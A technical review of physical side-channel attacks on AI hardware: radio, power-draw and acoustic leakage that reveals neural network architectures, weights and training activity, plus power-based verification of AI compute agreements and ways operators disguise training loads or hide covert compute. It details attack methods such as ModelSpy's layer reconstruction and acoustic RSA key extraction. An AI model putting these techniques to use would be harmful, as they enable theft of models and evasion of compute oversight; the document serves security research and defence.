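Xiao and colleagues used a trained neural network to analyse the signal instead of inspecting it by eye. They published their system, ModelSpy, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. It labels every layer of a network that was not in its training data and estimates the layer's settings. The receiver and antenna fit in a 20-litre backpack, and they imagine an attacker posing as maintenance staff in the corridor outside an AI company's office.

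As in the earlier work, memory access produces the signal by making a carrier stronger and weaker. The team tuned the receiver to 5 GHz, just below the Wi-Fi channels. The memory clocks of all five tested cards run above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range, yet the team could detect the same computation at frequencies from 5 to 6 GHz. They attribute this to memory access changing the carrier's strength in sudden steps, which spreads energy widely around the carrier.

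I doubt that this fully explains the signal. In the paper's formula, the contribution shrinks as the frequency moves away from the carrier, and the clock's significant peaks all lie within 10 MHz of its base frequency. A usable signal hundreds of megahertz away may therefore come from another part of the card. The source matters for datacentre GPUs because their memory may radiate very differently.

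ModelSpy's software removes spikes from the recording and averages it from 8 million samples a second down to 10,000. At this resolution, a layer that lasts several milliseconds is still visible, but a single multiplication is not. The neural network then labels each remaining sample with a layer type, using the rest of the recording as context because some layers often follow others. Separate estimators work out the settings, such as a convolution's kernel size or the number of attention heads in a transformer (the type of network behind language models).

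Training such a system takes many labelled examples, and labelling antenna recordings by hand is slow. The researchers got around this with NVIDIA's profiling software, which logs a GPU's memory reads and writes from inside the machine along with the layer that caused them. These logs rise and fall in much the same way as the radio signal. The team created 2,820 network architectures and used them as follows:

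- They trained ModelSpy on memory logs from 2,300 architectures.
- They adjusted it with antenna recordings of another 260.
- They tested it on antenna recordings of the last 260.

An antenna recorded only 520 of the 2,820 architectures. The attacker needs the profiler only on their own machine, before the attack.

The tests used five consumer cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series, with the antenna 1 metre from the computer by default. On average, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of layers' running time correctly and got 94.0% of the settings right. Each recording took 0.12 seconds on average.

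The 97.6% is calculated over moments in time rather than layers, so a long convolution contributes hundreds of correct samples, while a missed short layer adds only a few errors. Xiao and colleagues therefore also report an edit distance, which is the number of layer insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the reconstructed sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The average was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. For ResNet-101, a deep network with many side connections, it was 0.20.

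A method can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. The team adapted an older method, designed for a sensor on the GPU's power cable, to the same antenna recordings. The adapted method labelled 87.1% of the recording time correctly, but its edit distance was 0.49, or about one correction for every two layers.

The researchers trained four of the reconstructions to classify small images, and their accuracies differed from those of the originals by less than a percentage point. This is fairly weak evidence that the reconstructions are good enough to use, since many different designs do well on that task. A better test used the reconstructions to create images with small changes meant to fool the target network. An attacker who can't see inside the target normally creates such images on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. Using ModelSpy's reconstruction as the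 substitute raised the success rate by an average of about 20 percentage points over a mixture of standard networks, and brought it to within 4% of the rate with the exact architecture.

### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

For the harder conditions, the team used one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 architectures that were not in the training data.

| Condition | Running time labelled correctly | Settings estimated correctly |
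| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | not stated |

Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres. Accuracy fell by half between 5 and 7 metres, although a far-field signal loses only about 3 dB over that distance. The signal loses about 16 dB between 1 and 6 metres, so at 1 metre it is well above the minimum the attack needs. A wall that absorbs a few decibels hardly matters there, but it might stop the attack at 5 metres. The team tested walls and long distances separately, so the results don't show that ModelSpy works through a wall from 6 metres away.

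Even at 5 metres, the reconstruction may be poorer than its 86.7% accuracy makes it look. The older method had about the same accuracy and got half of the layers wrong. The errors at 5 metres may be of a different kind, but the paper gives no edit distance for that range.

Better equipment would extend the range. In a preliminary experiment with a parabolic dish, the attack worked from over 10 metres away. If the signal weakens by 6 dB with each doubling of distance, even close to the source, 20 dB of shielding would cut a range of 6 metres to about 60 centimetres.

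Unfamiliar software and hardware reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more than walls did. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common software libraries for neural networks, carry out the same layer in different ways. When the researchers trained ModelSpy only on PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. Training it on both raised accuracy to 95.0%. When they tested it on a different card from the one used in training, accuracy averaged 91.6% within the 30 series and 85.5% within the 40 series, but 70.5% when the two cards came from different series.

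These losses matter less where the attacker can train on the same card and software as the target, though a large AI company's own software would be hard to get. ModelSpy also has trouble with designs that contain layers or settings missing from its training data, which makes it less useful for discovering trade secrets.

The evidence on large language models is thin. The tests included variants of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with an average edit distance of 0.093. For newer models, the paper only shows traces with a visible repeating pattern, labelled Llama and ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the second trace presumably comes from a related open model. The researchers expect the method to extend to these newer models but didn't measure how well it reconstructs them.

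A big model also runs on several GPUs at once, often with a different group of layers on each, so several parts of the model radiate at the same time. The team suggests using several antennas to separate the signals but leaves this to future work. Popular Science's headline *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* is misleading, because the experiments involved single consumer cards and the listener doesn't break into anything.

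Xiao and colleagues propose two defenses: radio jamming, which would also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, and running dummy computations on the same GPU, which would slow down the real ones. Liang and colleagues had already suggested dummy computations, along with adding short, useless layers to mislead the listener. A busy server may get some of this protection anyway because it often runs several jobs at once, but neither group tested how much that helps.

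### Looking for weights at one metre

Horvath and colleagues, whose *Kraken* attack recovered weights with a probe on the chip, also tried to detect weights with an antenna. Their target was an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, running Llama 3.2 1B. They placed the antenna 25 cm from the chip with nothing in between, and then 100 cm away behind glass.

The researchers chose a different carrier, the 2,565 MHz clock of the processor cores. The memory radiated most strongly, as in the other experiments, but its signal mainly shows which operations are running. Weights affect the signal through the arithmetic circuits. The core clock is physically closer to the data, although its signal is much weaker at a distance. The radio shifts this carrier down to zero frequency and keeps only the changes in its strength, so it needs just 4 million samples a second and costs much less than equipment that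 records the whole spectrum.

The paper describes these results as far-field, which is debatable. For the chip, which is 2.5 cm wide, the usual formula gives a far-field boundary about 1 cm away. If the whole card radiates, the boundary is about 1.5 metres away, and both antennas were inside it. The researchers acknowledge that the chip may not be the part that radiates. The distinction matters mostly for extrapolation, because a measurement inside the boundary is a poor guide to signal strength at 5 or 10 metres.

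Some workload information was visible in the trace without statistical analysis. The model generates each token in one pass through the network, and each pass appeared as a separate block, with the first longer than the rest, so a listener could count the tokens in a reply. Larger batches lengthened the blocks, though not in proportion.

For the data itself, the team began with leakage tests. With 50,000 traces, they found a clear difference between fixed and random inputs. Detecting a change to a single weight took 300,000 traces. In these tests every slot in the batch held the same input, repeated 32 or 128 times, which probably makes the signal stronger and more regular than on a real server, where each slot normally holds a different user's text. For the weight tests, the researchers also combined results from aligning the traces at several points, because the timing varied from run to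 run. Using several alignments gives more chances to cross the threshold by luck, so the weight results are somewhat less reliable than those of an ordinary leakage test.

They then tried to recover three weights from behind the glass. They assumed that seven of the eight weights in each stored result were already known, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They ran 4,000 inputs 500 times each, collecting 2 million traces, and averaged the repeats, which cuts random noise by about 27 dB. Correlation analysis gave the three true weights key ranks of 0, 4 and 11, where 0 is the top candidate.

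These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If the signal contained no information about a weight, the true value would rank in the top 12 of 5,106 candidates about once in 425 attempts, and this happened for all three weights. However, the paper presents them as examples and gives no success rate for all the weights the team tried. If these were the best of many, the leakage is weaker than it looks. The antenna at 25 cm gave better results than the one at 100 cm, with half as many traces.

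The assumption about the other seven weights removes most of the difficulty. Without it, a language model's fixed embeddings obstruct the attacker, as they do at close range. The attacker would also need the server to process thousands of known inputs hundreds of times each. Recording time isn't the main obstacle, since 2 million passes would take about 11 hours at 50 passes a second. The same recordings can be reused to look for other weights in the first layer, but to work out the inputs to a later layer, the attacker has to know the weights of the layers before it.

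Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leakage "is not yet practical". Shielding is hard to apply against an attacker with a probe and full access to the board, but they think metal shielding would be enough against a distant attacker, without shuffling or masking.

ModelSpy reconstructs most of a network's layers from a recording that lasts a fraction of a second, whereas 2 million passes only narrowed one weight to a short list of candidates, even with its seven neighbours known in advance. Architecture leakage at a few metres is therefore well demonstrated for single consumer cards, while data leakage is detectable at 1 metre but barely exploitable.

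### Transmitting a signal at the target

All these attacks are passive, so their range depends on what the machine happens to radiate. *Injected and Leaked*, a 2026 paper from researchers in Hong Kong and Guangzhou, explores what happens when the attacker supplies the carrier. The attacker transmits a steady radio tone at a device, and the device's wiring picks it up. Components such as amplifiers and power converters don't respond in exact proportion to their input, and part of their output depends on the square of it. If the input is a secret signal S plus the injected tone C, then:

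(S + C)² = S² + 2SC + C²

The middle term is the tone amplitude-modulated by the secret signal. The wiring radiates it back at the tone's frequency, which the attacker chose because it travels well. This allows slow signals that would normally stay inside the device to escape. The researchers tested four common types of component and could detect the secret signals only when they transmitted the tone.

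They then tested 11 household devices, including headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. With a transmitter of about 60 milliwatts, the maximum range was 6 metres, though they defined this as the distance at which they still recognised the signal in 5 of 30 attempts. With a $415 amplifier that raised the power to 10 watts, they recovered audible speech from headphones 30 metres away. Concrete weakened the signal by at most 6 dB, consistent with the small losses through walls in ModelSpy.

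The result most relevant to computing is that the signal reflected from a lamp's power converter showed how bright the lamp was, and so how much power it drew. Accelerators also have power converters, and their load varies with the work. The paper didn't test a GPU or a server, and its method suits slow signals, up to some tens of kilohertz. It might therefore reveal when a training step begins and ends, but it is much less suited to finding individual weights. The attacker also loses some secrecy, because a defender can monitor for an unexpected radio tone.

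### Datacentre cards

A brief search found no antenna measurements of a datacentre GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100 or B200, or of several cards running together, so applying the consumer results to either involves a good deal of guesswork. The antenna experiments used computers in ordinary cases, and in the RTX 4090 experiment the only barrier was glass, which does little to stop radio waves. Datacentre servers usually sit in metal enclosures, although openings and cables can still let radiation out.

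When several GPUs work on different layers or for different users, their signals overlap at nearly the same frequencies, which would confuse a system like ModelSpy. GPUs that do the same work in sync might produce a stronger combined pattern that is easier to detect but contains less information about any one GPU.

Researchers have started to measure datacentre cards through another side channel, power draw, which does not require an antenna. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) both report measurements on an NVIDIA H200 NVL. The recordings released with this work are of the card's power draw.

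## Power draw, from the card's cable to the grid connection

A meter on the power feed gives a listener more detail the closer it is to the card. Near the card, the current shows the individual layers of a neural network. At the grid connection, only slow changes in power draw remain, but in a large training cluster these are big enough to worry power companies.

### At the card's power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. The attacker sends one batch of inputs through an unknown network and needs to know the size of the inputs but not their contents. The card finishes each operation before it starts the next, so the current drops sharply between operations.

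The team analysed the recordings much as ModelSpy later did, using one neural network to label the operations and others to estimate each layer's settings. They trained these on recordings from 500 known networks. A final calculation adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the labels were 96.8% accurate, and most mistakes involved short or rare operations, such as average pooling. The researchers recovered the settings of convolutional layers with 96% to 97% accuracy and the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, the average edit distance was 0.118, or about one correction for every eight or nine operations. ModelSpy's antenna attack averaged 0.14, but on different networks.

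The attack also worked on a second card of the same model in a different computer. When the training data included only other card models, accuracy fell to between 61% and 94%, depending on how similar those models were to the target. Other GPUs in the machine did not disrupt the attack if their cables were more than 7 mm away. An unrelated job on the same GPU did disrupt it, and accuracy fell below 50% once that job used 45% to 50% of the card.

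Maia and colleagues report that the signal depends on the kind of operation and not on the values processed. This is probably true of ordinary inputs at their sampling rate, but it can't be true in general, because the data alone can noticeably change a datacentre GPU's power draw. They showed that the signal leaks a model's architecture, and didn't try to recover its weights.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a datacentre card's power draw shows if it is training a model, running one, or doing something else. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of an H200 NVL and recorded 930 five-second traces. These covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and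 non-AI workloads with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, when the GPU changes the weights. Memory speed limits this phase, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the power dips, and inference has no such phase. Nearly all of the AI workloads' signal was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second, hardly changed the accuracy. The $3 sensor samples slightly faster than that, although nobody has tried it on an H200.

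### What each stage removes

If a capacitor or battery acts as a simple filter with time constant τ, a swing at frequency f keeps this fraction of its size:

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

A filter with a time constant of 50 milliseconds preserves 95% of the amplitude of a swing that repeats once a second, but only 3% at 100 Hz and less than 0.02% at 20 kHz. It would therefore remove the fine detail in the H200 recordings but leave a slow cycle almost unchanged.

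*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the equipment in a modern datacentre smooths the load. The time scales below are approximate.

| Stage | What smooths the current | Swings it largely removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card | Voltage regulators and their capacitors | Shorter than about 1 ms |
| Rack power supplies | Capacitors, in NVIDIA's GB300 rack | Up to about 60 ms |
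| Building | Conventional backup batteries | Few, because they are there for power cuts |
| Site | Transformers, which store very little energy | Almost none of the slow ones |
| Rack, if fitted | Batteries with fast controls | Seconds to tens of seconds |

The Rubin rack's larger energy store might extend the 60 milliseconds to a few tenths of a second. That would weaken a one-second cycle without removing it.

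The current between the grid and the racks alternates at 50 or 60 Hz, and its amplitude rises with the load. The mains current therefore acts as a carrier, and changes in load modulate it. On a 60 Hz grid, a load that rises and falls once a second produces sidebands at 59 and 61 Hz, which transformers pass along with the 60 Hz current.

Summing the power draw of many racks also blurs the signal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's report on a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, notes that the power peaks of different racks are milliseconds apart even when they all work on one training job. Fluctuations shorter than these offsets partly cancel in the total, while cycles lasting a second or more grow with each added rack.

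### Reading a neighbour's load from shared wiring

Some detail reaches the building's wiring because the power supplies create a new signal. Their circuits switch tens of thousands of times a second and leave a faint voltage ripple on the line. The ripple grows with the load. In 2018, Islam and Ren showed in a small test datacentre that one tenant could measure this ripple at its own outlet and follow the other tenants' power use. They were studying an attacker who wants to overload the building and needs to know when the other tenants are already drawing a lot of power.

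The test used ordinary servers. The ripple shows only the combined load of many machines, not the work inside any one of them. A tenant whose single training job accounted for most of the load would be the easiest to follow. Power-line filters should weaken the ripple.

Malicious software can also make a GPU send a deliberate signal. In the MagWhisper experiments, presented at INFOCOM 2026, researchers received such a signal through a wall and from inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). A gigahertz variant carried 133 bits a second over 14 metres.

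### The rhythm of a training cluster

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, published power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. They report that power drops while the GPUs exchange results, anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the energy in the swings lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. In extreme cases, a single datacentre's power can swing by tens of megawatts.

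These swings are a problem for the grid because some of its natural frequencies are in the same range. Long transmission lines can oscillate below 1 Hz and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern at the rack, the datacentre and the utility connection. An outsider with a suitable meter on the feed would also see this pattern.

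Sources disagree about how deep the dips are. Jensen and colleagues say that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds, so a job on 50,000 GPUs would drop from 35 to 7 megawatts. Siemens Energy's *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025) reports swings between about 40% and 100% of full load, citing a white paper from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models a drop of only about 30%. Software may explain some of the difference, since a training program that communicates while it computes spends less time waiting.

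This limits how well a listener can estimate the size of a job from the size of a swing. A 28-megawatt swing could come from 50,000 GPUs of 700 watts each if their power falls by 80%, or from about 133,000 if it falls by 30%. The steady part of the load is a better guide to the number of GPUs if the listener knows their model and what else is running at the site.

The time between dips is the length of a training step. An observer who also knows the number of GPUs can roughly estimate the arithmetic in each step, which depends mainly on the model's size multiplied by the amount of text in the batch. A large model with small batches can give the same estimate as a small model with large ones, so the observer can't work out the number of parameters from power data alone.

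Interruptions should be among the easiest events to see. When the job saves a copy of the model or a machine fails, the whole cluster may drop to low power for longer than usual before starting again. Jensen and colleagues say this happens every few minutes, often unpredictably. A competitor could learn when a run began, how often it failed and when it ended.

*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a paper on the readings grid operators collect from their substations, describes how a job spread over several campuses gives each of them the same rhythm in power draw. Someone with readings from several substations might therefore work out which datacentres were training a model together. The paper describes the communication phase as a brief spike in power, while the production readings show a dip, but the timing would match across sites either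 way.

A datacentre's ordinary power logs would reveal much less. In the GB200 cluster, the rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds. Anyone with these logs could see jobs start and stop but would have trouble measuring a step that lasts a second.

### Detecting training with a building meter

A purpose-built meter could do better, at least in simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the training rhythm in simulated power readings from a whole facility. The rhythm wanders because each step lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, and an overheated chip or a congested network link changes the step time for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 Hz.

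Their solution comes from sonar. The software splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in every frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around:

V = (1/N) × the highest possible value of (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps)

N is the number of frames. The software expresses strength as a logarithm relative to the typical level in that frame, and counts jumps in steps of 0.0625 Hz. V is high for training because its rhythm drifts slowly, and low for inference because requests arrive irregularly and no single frequency stays strong for long.

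This method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings that contained no training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

The training half of the simulation is Ko and Zhu's model, whose settings come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues made up the inference half and haven't checked it against real traces. This is a serious gap because some inference is periodic too. For example, servers working through a large batch of stored prompts may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. Even the power controller of a single A100 produced an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The 96% result shows that the method can track a rhythm that drifts, but the false-alarm rate in a real datacentre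 could be very different.

Measurements on one card can't settle this, because a single GPU never has to wait for other GPUs. On the A100, the training rhythm changed power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. If the power draw of real clusters dips by 80%, rather than the 30% in the model, they should be easier to detect than the simulated ones.

### Checking agreements on AI computing

Researchers who study international AI agreements want to use the same leakage with the operator's knowledge. An agreement might ban large training runs or require companies to declare them, and inspectors would need to check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists synchronised power changes among the possible signs of training.

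The GPU already measures its own power and activity. Gargiulo and Kulp report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) could recognise training from these readings, taken once a second, with about 98% accuracy. But the operator controls the software that collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from permitted work. A separate meter owned by the inspectors avoids this problem, although someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

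The main objection is that an operator could disguise the load. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be possible at little cost in performance, for instance by adding servers to a job gradually. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on the H200:

- splitting the optimiser update into small pieces;
- slowing the training down;
- mixing training steps with decoy inference;
- mixing decoy inference with low-rank adaptation.

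The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A detector trained on three of them caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, unless the fourth was low-rank adaptation with decoys, which it caught 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief power dip of an optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise often evaded the detector, so a new disguise could defeat it.

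Inspectors may not need to anticipate every way an operator could disguise a workload. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recorded the operator's permitted work in advance, then flagged anything that looked different. On a test day when short episodes of training were hidden among declared inference, the method detected all 188 scored episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The tests used only one AI model, a small one with 168 million parameters, and the simulated operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

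The reference recording is the weak point, because if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record the permitted work, the detector learns to accept training. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold was enough to make the detector miss one kind of concealed training entirely. The inspectors' tests would not reveal the problem, because the detector still raised no alarm on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training.

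Disguising a whole cluster from a building meter was harder in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. Adding random pauses between steps wastes time, and the detector still found at least 76% of the recordings disguised this way. Varying how much data each step processes worked better. It hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings without slowing the hardware, but the model learned less from the same data. In a test with a 30-million-parameter language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. The detector also has many chances to catch a run over a day of monitoring, and it caught 87% of these runs with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large model would need.

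An inspector may also want to know how much computing took place, since agreements could set a limit on the number of operations. A US executive order, for example, temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Power seems like a natural measure because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. An operator who does the declared work more cheaply than the inspectors expect can spend the difference on hidden work:

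hidden operations ≤ ((highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + spare overhead energy) / cost of a hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each of which could plausibly use 8 to 12 units of energy. Running them all at 8 units uses 800, which is 400 below the plausible maximum of 1,200. If a hidden operation uses 4 units, the operator can run 100 of them without exceeding that maximum.

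Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, made these measurements on A100 GPUs. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and hidden work may use a faster one. This worst case combines the extremes of several measurements, which a real program might not reach all at once, but a schedule the researchers constructed did hide work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, which can include letting inspectors rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. Without such access, power readings are much better at showing whether a cluster is training than how much computing it does.

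### Load smoothing

Datacentre operators have their own reasons to hide the training rhythm, since utilities may limit how fast the load changes and how strongly it oscillates. The simplest method is to give the GPUs useless work whenever they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this with extra matrix multiplications and slows training by less than 5%. The operator of the GB200 cluster continuously runs a similar program, which can draw almost 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that the program completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster.

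This is the best evidence that Scher and Thiergart were right about cheap disguises, but it conflicts with the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector still found every run when they raised the low-power phase towards the level of the high-power one. Both results could be correct, because the operator only needed to make the pulses small enough for the grid, and a ripple too small to notice on a graph may still be detectable over five minutes. Running the detector on the smoothed cluster's readings would resolve the question, but neither paper includes this test.

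Batteries smooth the load without wasting as much energy. In the *EasyRider* design, a battery beside each rack absorbs sudden changes, so the draw from the grid follows the rack's load gradually, over tens of seconds. With a time constant of 10 seconds, a swing that repeats once a second shrinks to about 1.6% of its size. The 28-megawatt swing of a 50,000-GPU job would shrink to roughly 0.45 megawatts, about 2% of the average load, which a good meter could probably still detect by averaging over many cycles. Slower swings shrink less. The trace used to test the prototype has its deepest dips every 22 seconds, and about a third of a swing that slow would remain.

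Where energy storage is installed determines who can still measure the power swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes batteries for the slow swings and supercapacitors for the fast ones, installed where the site connects to the grid. That would make the swings harder to measure from outside the site but leave them in the building's wiring, where a neighbouring tenant might measure them. Storage in the rack protects against measurement in both places, though not against a probe on the card's cable.

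An energy store large enough to flatten the load completely would hide the training steps from a meter on the grid side. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate a store that large. They suggest that inspectors put a second meter between the store and the GPUs, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

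## Sound and vibration

A microphone can pick up fan noise and the whine of vibrating coils and capacitors without any connection to the machine or its wiring. The whine could reveal rapid changes in load, but fan noise follows the load only over seconds or minutes.

### Coils, capacitors and fans

Coil whine comes mostly from a card's voltage regulators. The force on a coil's windings grows with the square of the current, so if a steady current I₀ carries a small variation i, the force is proportional to:

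(I₀ + i)² = I₀² + 2I₀i + i²

The middle term is the largest changing part, so the coil vibrates in step with the load. A load that rises and falls 5,000 times a second produces a 5 kHz tone. A training rhythm that repeats every second is far too slow to hear, but it can make an existing whine louder and quieter. The only significant delay is the sound's travel time, about 3 milliseconds per metre.

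A microphone's bandwidth limits how much detail a listener gets. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2014) puts the limit at under 20 kHz for common microphones and a few hundred kHz for ultrasound microphones. These bandwidths are far too low to resolve individual multiplications, but they can resolve larger events. Nearly all of the signal that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training on an H200 was below 20 kHz, and ModelSpy identified layers from 10,000 averaged samples a second. A microphone is therefore fast enough to pick up workload leakage and some architecture leakage, if the sound is loud enough and follows the current closely. The sound will be somewhat distorted, because components resonate at some frequencies and barely move at others.

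Coil whine changes with the workload. HWCooling's *"All" graphics cards in in-depth coil whine analysis* compares consumer cards between 4 and 20 kHz in four game tests and one rendering program, because the whine varies from scene to scene. In the site's earlier tests, switching between 12 power supplies hardly changed the spectrum, which suggests the whine depends mainly on the card.

A fan produces a tone at a frequency equal to its number of blades times its revolutions per second, so a seven-bladed fan turning 100 times a second produces a 700 Hz tone. By a common engineering rule, sound power rises with the fifth power of fan speed, so a fan that turns 20% faster is about 4 dB louder. Fan speed responds to temperature, and the heatsink smooths temperature changes much as a capacitor smooths an electrical signal. If the heatsink has a time constant of 20 seconds, the capacitor filter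 formula predicts that 92% of a load swing that repeats every five minutes will pass through, but less than 1% of one that repeats every second. Fan noise can therefore reveal when a long job starts and stops, but not its training steps.

### An encryption key from a laptop's whine

Genkin, Shamir and Tromer used low-bandwidth sound recordings to extract full 4,096-bit RSA keys within an hour from laptops running GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. They recorded the sound with either a mobile phone beside the laptop or a more sensitive microphone up to 4 metres away.

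An RSA private key is built from two large prime numbers. To decrypt a message, GnuPG divided it by each prime and used the remainder in about two thousand multiplications. The attacker chose messages whose remainder depended on one unknown bit of a prime.

If an attacker knows that a five-bit prime starts with 1 and wants the next bit, they send 10111 (23 in decimal), which has a 0 in the unknown position and ones after it. If the prime is 11101 (29), the message is smaller than the prime and stays 10111. If the prime is 10011 (19), the message is reduced to the remainder, 00100 (4). With full-size numbers, the message keeps its long row of ones if the unknown bit is 1 and becomes a random-looking number if it is 0, and the multiplications that follow sound different in the two cases. The attacker records the bit and sends a new message to find the next one. They can calculate the rest of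 the key from the top half of one prime, so they need to find only roughly a thousand bits this way, which allows about 3.5 seconds per bit in a one-hour attack.

The attack works because a single bit affects a long stretch of computation. It needs a target that keeps decrypting the attacker's messages, such as an email program that decrypts automatically. GnuPG's developers blocked it by mixing a random number into each message before decryption.

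The result is good evidence that a microphone can pick up data-dependent differences in a processor's work, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to extract a neural network's weights from sound. Each weight contributes one product to a sum, and no known input makes a single weight change the nature of thousands of other multiplications.

Genkin and colleagues found a similar signal in the electric potential of the computer's chassis. An attacker could measure it by touching the machine with a bare hand or by connecting to the ground wire at the far end of a VGA, USB or Ethernet cable. In a loud data hall this might work better than a microphone, because fan noise doesn't mask a voltage on a wire.

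*SoK: Acoustic Side Channels* (Wang, Nagaraja et al., 2023) begins its survey in the 1950s, when British intelligence recovered the key of an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine from its sound. Later researchers recovered typed text from keyboards, printed text from dot-matrix printers, designs from 3D printers and images from the hum of a monitor's power supply. The survey argues that the monitor method extends to any digital circuit whose current varies with its workload, which would include accelerators. However, its table of attacks has one entry for cooling fans and none for AI hardware.

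There is little evidence on how well defenses work, and only three of the 21 entries in the survey's table of countermeasures include a test. In one, the researchers tested foam, greater distance and a separate room as defenses against eavesdropping on a printer. They concluded that keeping microphones out of the printer's room stops most attacks.

### Recognising networks on a graphics card

At least one experiment has recorded the sound of accelerators running neural networks. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) used a small microphone with a 3D-printed reflector to record a consumer graphics card (an RTX 2060 Super) and a Jetson Nano. They removed the desktop computer's side panel and fixed the graphics card's fan at 60% of full speed, so that changes in fan noise wouldn't reveal what the card was running. They recorded training and test data on different days.

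The classifier's task was to identify which image-recognition network was running. In the hardest test, the sound came from a variant missing from the classifier's training data, and the task was to identify the variant's family.

| Task | RTX 2060 Super, best result | Jetson Nano, best result | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name one of 10 networks (7 on the Jetson) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 10% (14%) |
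| Name one of 23 variants (17 on the Jetson) | 68.8% | 85.6% | 4% (6%) |
| Name the family of an unfamiliar variant | 42.1% | 37.0% | 11% (14%) |

These are the best results from four classifiers on four sets of images. For the conventional classifiers, the researchers also chose the settings that scored highest on the test recordings, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse. The 85.5% result was with the microphone 10 cm away. The same classifier scored 63.5% at 60 cm and 49.0% at 120 cm, still well above guessing.

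Some of this signal may not have been sound. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a computer's built-in microphone picked up electromagnetic fields from the processor, and a microphone 10 cm from a graphics card could do the same. Arefin and Serwadda checked that their device responds to sound, but they don't report blocking the sound to see whether the signal disappeared. The classifier may also have used running time. One of its ten most useful measurements on the Jetson was the sum of all samples, which can depend on a recording's length.

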